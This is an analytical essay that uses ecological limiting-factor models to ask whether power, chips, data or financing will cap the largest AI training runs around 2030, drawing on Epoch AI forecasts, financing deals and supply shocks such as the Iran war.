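Several authors argue that a single input limits AI, but they disagree about which. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this input is power. It proposes a law in which AI capability grows with available power multiplied by innovation across the whole system, measured in tokens per joule. This product is consistent with Liebig's barrel, which divides the nitrogen supply by the nitrogen in each gram of crop. Multiplying power by tokens per joule is the same calculation, since it equals dividing power by joules per token. The result is the ceiling set by power, and it leaves out chips.

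*Position* (2026), a paper about inference, states the minimum rule openly:

tokens per second = min(K/c, P/e) × U

K is the chips' computing speed in FLOP per second, and c is the FLOP needed per token. P is the electricity that reaches the computers, in watts, and e is the energy needed per token, in joules. U is the share of the resulting capacity that the operator uses. The paper compares the effect to a wooden barrel, but calls the formula a local approximation for periods too short for much substitution. That limit is sensible, and it excludes a run planned for 2030.

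*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that AI systems produced about 125 tokens per person per day worldwide in mid-2024, while AI's electricity could have supported 44,500. According to AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026), the paper concludes that hardware deployment was the limit at 2024 levels and that power could become the limit by 2028.

The gap is weak evidence for this. The figure of 44,500 is based on AI's electricity consumption of 65 terawatt-hours a year. If AI consumed that electricity, none of it went unused for lack of chips, and the gap must come from training, idle machines or inefficient ones. The output figure also soon became outdated. *Photons = Tokens* cites an analysis that put global output in mid-2025 at 10 to 100 times the 2024 figure. With the same electricity, that would shrink the gap from about 350-fold to between 4-fold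 and 36-fold.

### When the lowest ceiling is too low

A single-bottleneck estimate is too low if it holds fixed something that developers can exchange for the scarce input. Time is the clearest example. Suppose a developer has spare chips, and power limits a three-month run to 10²⁹ FLOP. Doubling either the power or the training time raises this to 2 × 10²⁹, and doubling both raises it to 4 × 10²⁹. In Harpole and colleagues' terms, this is independent co-limitation, which can't occur under the strict minimum rule. It arises because a run consumes energy, which is power multiplied by time. Epoch AI let the length of runs vary between two and nine months, so its published range already includes much of this effect.

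A developer short of power but not of chips could also run more chips, each at a lower speed. A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, so it usually does more computation per joule. If a chip at 80% of its full speed drew only 60% of its full power, the same electricity could run two-thirds more chips and do a third more computation. These percentages are invented, and it is unclear how much the largest runs could gain. Epoch AI's power estimate excludes this option because it counts every chip at its peak demand, which is 1,700 watts for an H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment. Similarly, in QUEFTS, a maize plant short of nitrogen produces more grain per gram of nitrogen.

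Data is probably the easiest ceiling to exceed, because developers can train a larger model on the same text, although the extra computation improves the model less than usual. Unlike crop yield, which measures output, FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, not how good the model is. The data ceiling is therefore a judgement about when developers would stop finding the extra FLOP worthwhile.

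### When the lowest ceiling is too high

The opposite error comes from working out each ceiling as if the other inputs were free. Suppose a developer's budget could buy either power for a run of 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP or chips for a run of 4 × 10²⁹, and that costs rise in proportion to size. Both ceilings are 4 × 10²⁹, so their minimum is too. But the developer can't spend the same money twice. An even split buys power and chips for only 2 × 10²⁹, half the estimate. More generally,

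1/largest run = 1/a + 1/b

where a is the run that the whole budget could power, and b is the run for which it could buy chips. The two-organ plant follows the same formula, because it has one budget of effort to divide between leaves and roots.

The error shrinks if one input is much cheaper than the other, and recent deals give an idea of real costs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips for Anthropic. Lenders also provided about $15.2 billion to build data centres with a capacity of 1.43 GW, or $10.6 billion per GW. If the chips cost $34.5 billion per GW, $50 billion would buy 1.45 GW of chips alone or 4.7 GW of data centres alone. The lower ceiling is 1.45 GW, but the money pays for only 1.1 GW of both, so the minimum is about 30% too high. This estimate is rough because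 the debt may not cover the full cost of either. If power cost 40% as much as chips, as Epoch AI projected for 2030, the error would be 40%.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast avoids this error only if money is not the limit. The forecasters based their upper limits on the plans of utilities and manufacturers, and treated developers' willingness to pay as a separate question. They also assumed that power and chip supply would tend to grow together, but with a fixed budget, spending more on one would leave less for the other.

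Sources disagree about whether money is the limit. Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to stop growth soon, since lenders supported Anthropic's programme with nearly $50 billion even though the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. The Information calls capital, not computing, the emerging bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 GW by 2030. It puts the total investment required at close to $7 trillion. Its discussion featured executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. Such companies may find it harder to borrow than a leading developer backed by a large supplier.

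The Anthropic deals are good evidence that lenders will finance about 1 GW, but weaker evidence that they will finance 10 GW. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders without this protection, who would also be repaid last, wanted 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Broadcom and its partners hope to support more than 20 GW through 2028. On the same terms, that would take about $690 billion of debt and up to $580 billion of guarantees, although each guarantee shrinks as payments come in.

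Costs may also have risen. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW, and expected only the power to be hard to find. That projection works out to about $22 billion per GW, while the Anthropic deals suggest $45 billion. At the higher rate, 9 GW would cost about $400 billion, though the two per-GW figures may not cover the same things.

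The two errors won't necessarily cancel, because substitution matters most when developers have the time and money to redesign a run, while the shared budget matters most when money is short.

### What relieving one limit is worth

The choice of rule matters even more to anyone deciding whether to build power stations or chip factories. Suppose power allows a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and chips allow one of 3 × 10²⁹. The table, in units of 10²⁹ FLOP, compares the strict minimum with the reciprocal formula, under which more of either input always helps.

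| Rule | Neither doubled | Power doubled | Chips doubled | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Reciprocal formula | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Under the minimum rule, doubling the power makes the run only 1.5 times as large, because chips then run short. Doubling only the chips gains nothing, and doubling both doubles the size of the run. Under the reciprocal formula, doubling the power makes the run about 1.4 times as large, and doubling only the chips still makes it 1.25 times as large. If the two cost the same to double, power is the better choice under both rules.

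Under the minimum rule, extra chips would not enlarge the largest run, but halving the chip ceiling to 1.5 × 10²⁹ would shrink it by a quarter. A government that wanted to restrict the largest run could therefore cut an input that isn't the bottleneck, provided the cut exceeded the surplus.

Extra chips have some expected value even under the minimum rule, because nobody knows in advance which ceiling will be lowest. If Epoch AI's ranges for power and chips in 2030 are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, chips are the scarcer of the two about 30% of the time. In those cases a larger chip supply would allow a larger training run, much as extra nitrogen raises a crop's yield only in seasons when nitrogen is the limit.

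### One plant or a community

Ecologists found that a mixture of plants can respond to several nutrients even if only one nutrient limits each plant, because different plants can have different shortages. A training run at one campus is more like a single plant. Its chips work in step on the same computation and share a power supply, so a mixture of shortages is unlikely. A run spread over several campuses is closer to the mixture of plants. If one campus is short of power and another is short of chips, more of either could enlarge the run.

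The AI industry as a whole resembles a community, and its best-supplied member carries out the largest run. In the next example, developer A has enough power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and enough chips for 5 × 10²⁹. Developer B has enough power for 4 × 10²⁹ and enough chips for 3 × 10²⁹. The table again uses units of 10²⁹ FLOP.

| Run | Neither doubled | Power doubled | Chips doubled | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
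| Developer A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Developer B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Largest run | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Only one input, chips or power, limits each developer, but the largest training run grows when either input doubles for everyone. Epoch AI's calculation can't produce this result because it assumes that the best-supplied company has the same share of both inputs. The forecasters made this assumption because they had better data on chips than on power.

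Developers can also trade. If A sold B enough chips for 10²⁹ FLOP, B could complete a run of 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and A would still have more chips than it could power. Epoch AI describes similar arrangements that bring Google's chips to five sites, whose developers supply the land, permits and access to power. Such trade moves surpluses to where they are useful, which makes the industry's total supplies a better guide to what it can do. On the two-patch field, by contrast, the spare phosphorus on one patch was no use to the other.

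### What can still change before 2030

Developers can adjust most quickly by moving chips they already have from other work to training. In 2025 Epoch AI suggested that this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if total investment in computing slowed. The leading companies are also adding capacity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecasts that its data centres will grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to more than 10 GW in 2027.

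By Epoch AI's estimates of lead times, upgrading chip factories and building very large power plants could still raise the ceilings for a 2030 training run if work began by 2027. Most new chip factories and transmission lines begun in late 2026 would come too late to help.

The strict minimum therefore becomes more realistic as the date of the run approaches, and it works best for the inputs that are slowest to expand. By this reasoning, advanced chipmaking capacity is a better candidate than power for what ecologists call the ultimate limit. Power is more like nitrogen in a lake where cyanobacteria can fix it from the air, because developers can add more if they have a few years. Epoch AI offers some support for this, noting that the energy industry is less concentrated than chipmaking and that the United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010.

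The lead times are too uncertain to settle the question. Epoch AI lists one data centre, Meta's Hyperion, that will take four or five years to build, as long as a new chip factory. Grid connections could also delay power stations that developers have already paid for.

### Where training runs differ from plants

Companies can outbid other users for a scarce input, which algae can't do when phosphorus is short. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) calculates that TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was less than 3% of its revenue, so it could afford much more expensive power. An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and can earn more than $15,000 in rent. The AI industry may therefore never run short of an input that is scarce in the wider economy.

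Bidding has limits, though. Epoch AI notes that regulators in the United States examine utilities' prices, which could stop data centres from buying power away from other customers. Bidding also works less well once AI is the main user of a resource. According to SemiAnalysis, AI will take most of TSMC's N3 output by 2027, which leaves little output for AI companies to outbid phone and computer makers for.

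Companies also plan so that their inputs match. A developer that expects to have 1 GW of power orders about 1 GW of chips, and TSMC matched its packaging capacity to its supply of wafers. Ecologists had to look for a process that would make two nutrients equally scarce in so many places, but planning is an obvious one in the AI industry. The result would be simultaneous co-limitation, as in the plant whose nitrogen and phosphorus were equally scarce. A forecaster who names one bottleneck in a well-planned industry may be choosing between two nearly equal limits, in which case relieving only one would do little to increase the size of the largest training run.

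The amount of each input needed per unit of output changes much faster in AI training than in plants. Epoch AI finds that, since mid-2024, the records for power and computing capacity at a single data centre have doubled every 10 and 7 months respectively. Computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has therefore risen by about 43% a year, a rate that would quadruple it in four years. By comparison, in the QUEFTS crop model, the highest yield that a kilogram of nitrogen can support is little more than twice the lowest.

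Software changes the requirement too. For models with about 65 billion parameters, *Position* collects measurements of about 3.5 joules per token for a standard setup and about 1.2 for one that stores the model's numbers less precisely. The measurements come from different systems, so the comparison is only approximate. *Position* treats such gains as reducing the need for both power and computation, rather than as exchanging one for the other. The gains therefore make an estimated ceiling out of date, but they don't contradict the minimum rule.

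The last difference is that ecologists could classify 641 factorial experiments, but no developer will carry out the same record-breaking run four times with different supplies. Operators could do a similar test on one cluster by limiting the power, switching off some of the chips, and then doing both. The cuts would have to be small, because a large cut in chips might make them look like a second limiting factor. If a cluster has power for 10 units of output and chips for 12, a 10% cut in power lowers output to 9 and a 10% cut in chips changes nothing, but a 30% cut in chips lowers output to 8.4.

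*Position* proposes a test that doesn't require cutting any input. The test counts power as the scarce input if a cluster receives less energy per FLOP of capacity than its work requires. But the paper shows that the same H100s can pass or fail depending on whether engineers use the chips' peak speed or the speed they achieve in practice. And like a test on a bottle of lake water, this one can show only which input is short now, not how suppliers would respond over several years.

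### What supply shocks could show

Sudden shortages could partly substitute for experiments. A useful shortage would cut one input in some places but not others, for reasons unrelated to AI. Under the strict law of the minimum, if that input was the limit, computing should fall at once and leave the other inputs idle. Otherwise, computing should not change until the input's surplus is gone.

The war in Iran meets some of these conditions. It stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz from the end of February 2026, which cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and much of the third of its helium that comes from the Persian Gulf. Gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia but stayed stable in the United States, where export terminals were already at full capacity. In April Epoch AI predicted that chipmakers would keep getting the electricity and helium they needed,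 and that the main harm would be to planned data centres in Europe and Asia and to investment from the Gulf. Two weeks later, Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) was more pessimistic and presented the war as a physical constraint on the AI economy.

To test whether chips are the only limit, it is better to measure total computing power worldwide than to compare data-centre construction in Europe and Asia with construction in the United States. Projects cancelled in Europe may move to America, which would exaggerate the regional difference. If chips were the only limit, expensive gas would change where the chips went but not how many were running. If the worldwide total fell below its trend, something other than chips must also have been limiting it.

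Even that result would be hard to interpret, because the war affected several inputs at once. Gulf funds invest in AI companies elsewhere, and The Information notes that more expensive oil can raise inflation and so affect data centre funding everywhere. The closure was more like a change in farmyard manure, which supplies several nutrients, than a change in a single nutrient. Liebig's Saxon trials had the same weakness.

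A shock to chip supply alone would be easier to interpret, but it would leave no unaffected region to serve as a control. TSMC does nearly all the most advanced manufacturing and packaging of AI chips, so an earthquake that stopped its factories would affect every region. Power shortages are usually regional, so researchers may find places with and without one, but not the other two groups that a factorial experiment needs, which would have to differ from these in chip supply.

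According to the Stanford course page, the most constrained layer of the supply chain can charge the most. By that standard, chips were the limit in early 2026, when Epoch AI reports that TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix had operating margins above 50% and Nvidia had a gross margin of 70–75%. But these companies have few competitors, so they could charge high prices even without a shortage. A change in margins after a shock would be better evidence than the level of margins.

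China may be the closest example of a region short only of chips. American export rules restrict the chips it can buy, while Epoch AI notes that its power companies have installed more than 1,000 GW in a decade. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If China's largest training runs are only as large as its chip supply would predict, plentiful power is not making up for the shortage. If they are larger, Chinese developers have found substitutes, such as longer runs. The comparison would require Chinese and American developers to publish the size and length of their largest runs, and differences in funding and software would still complicate it.
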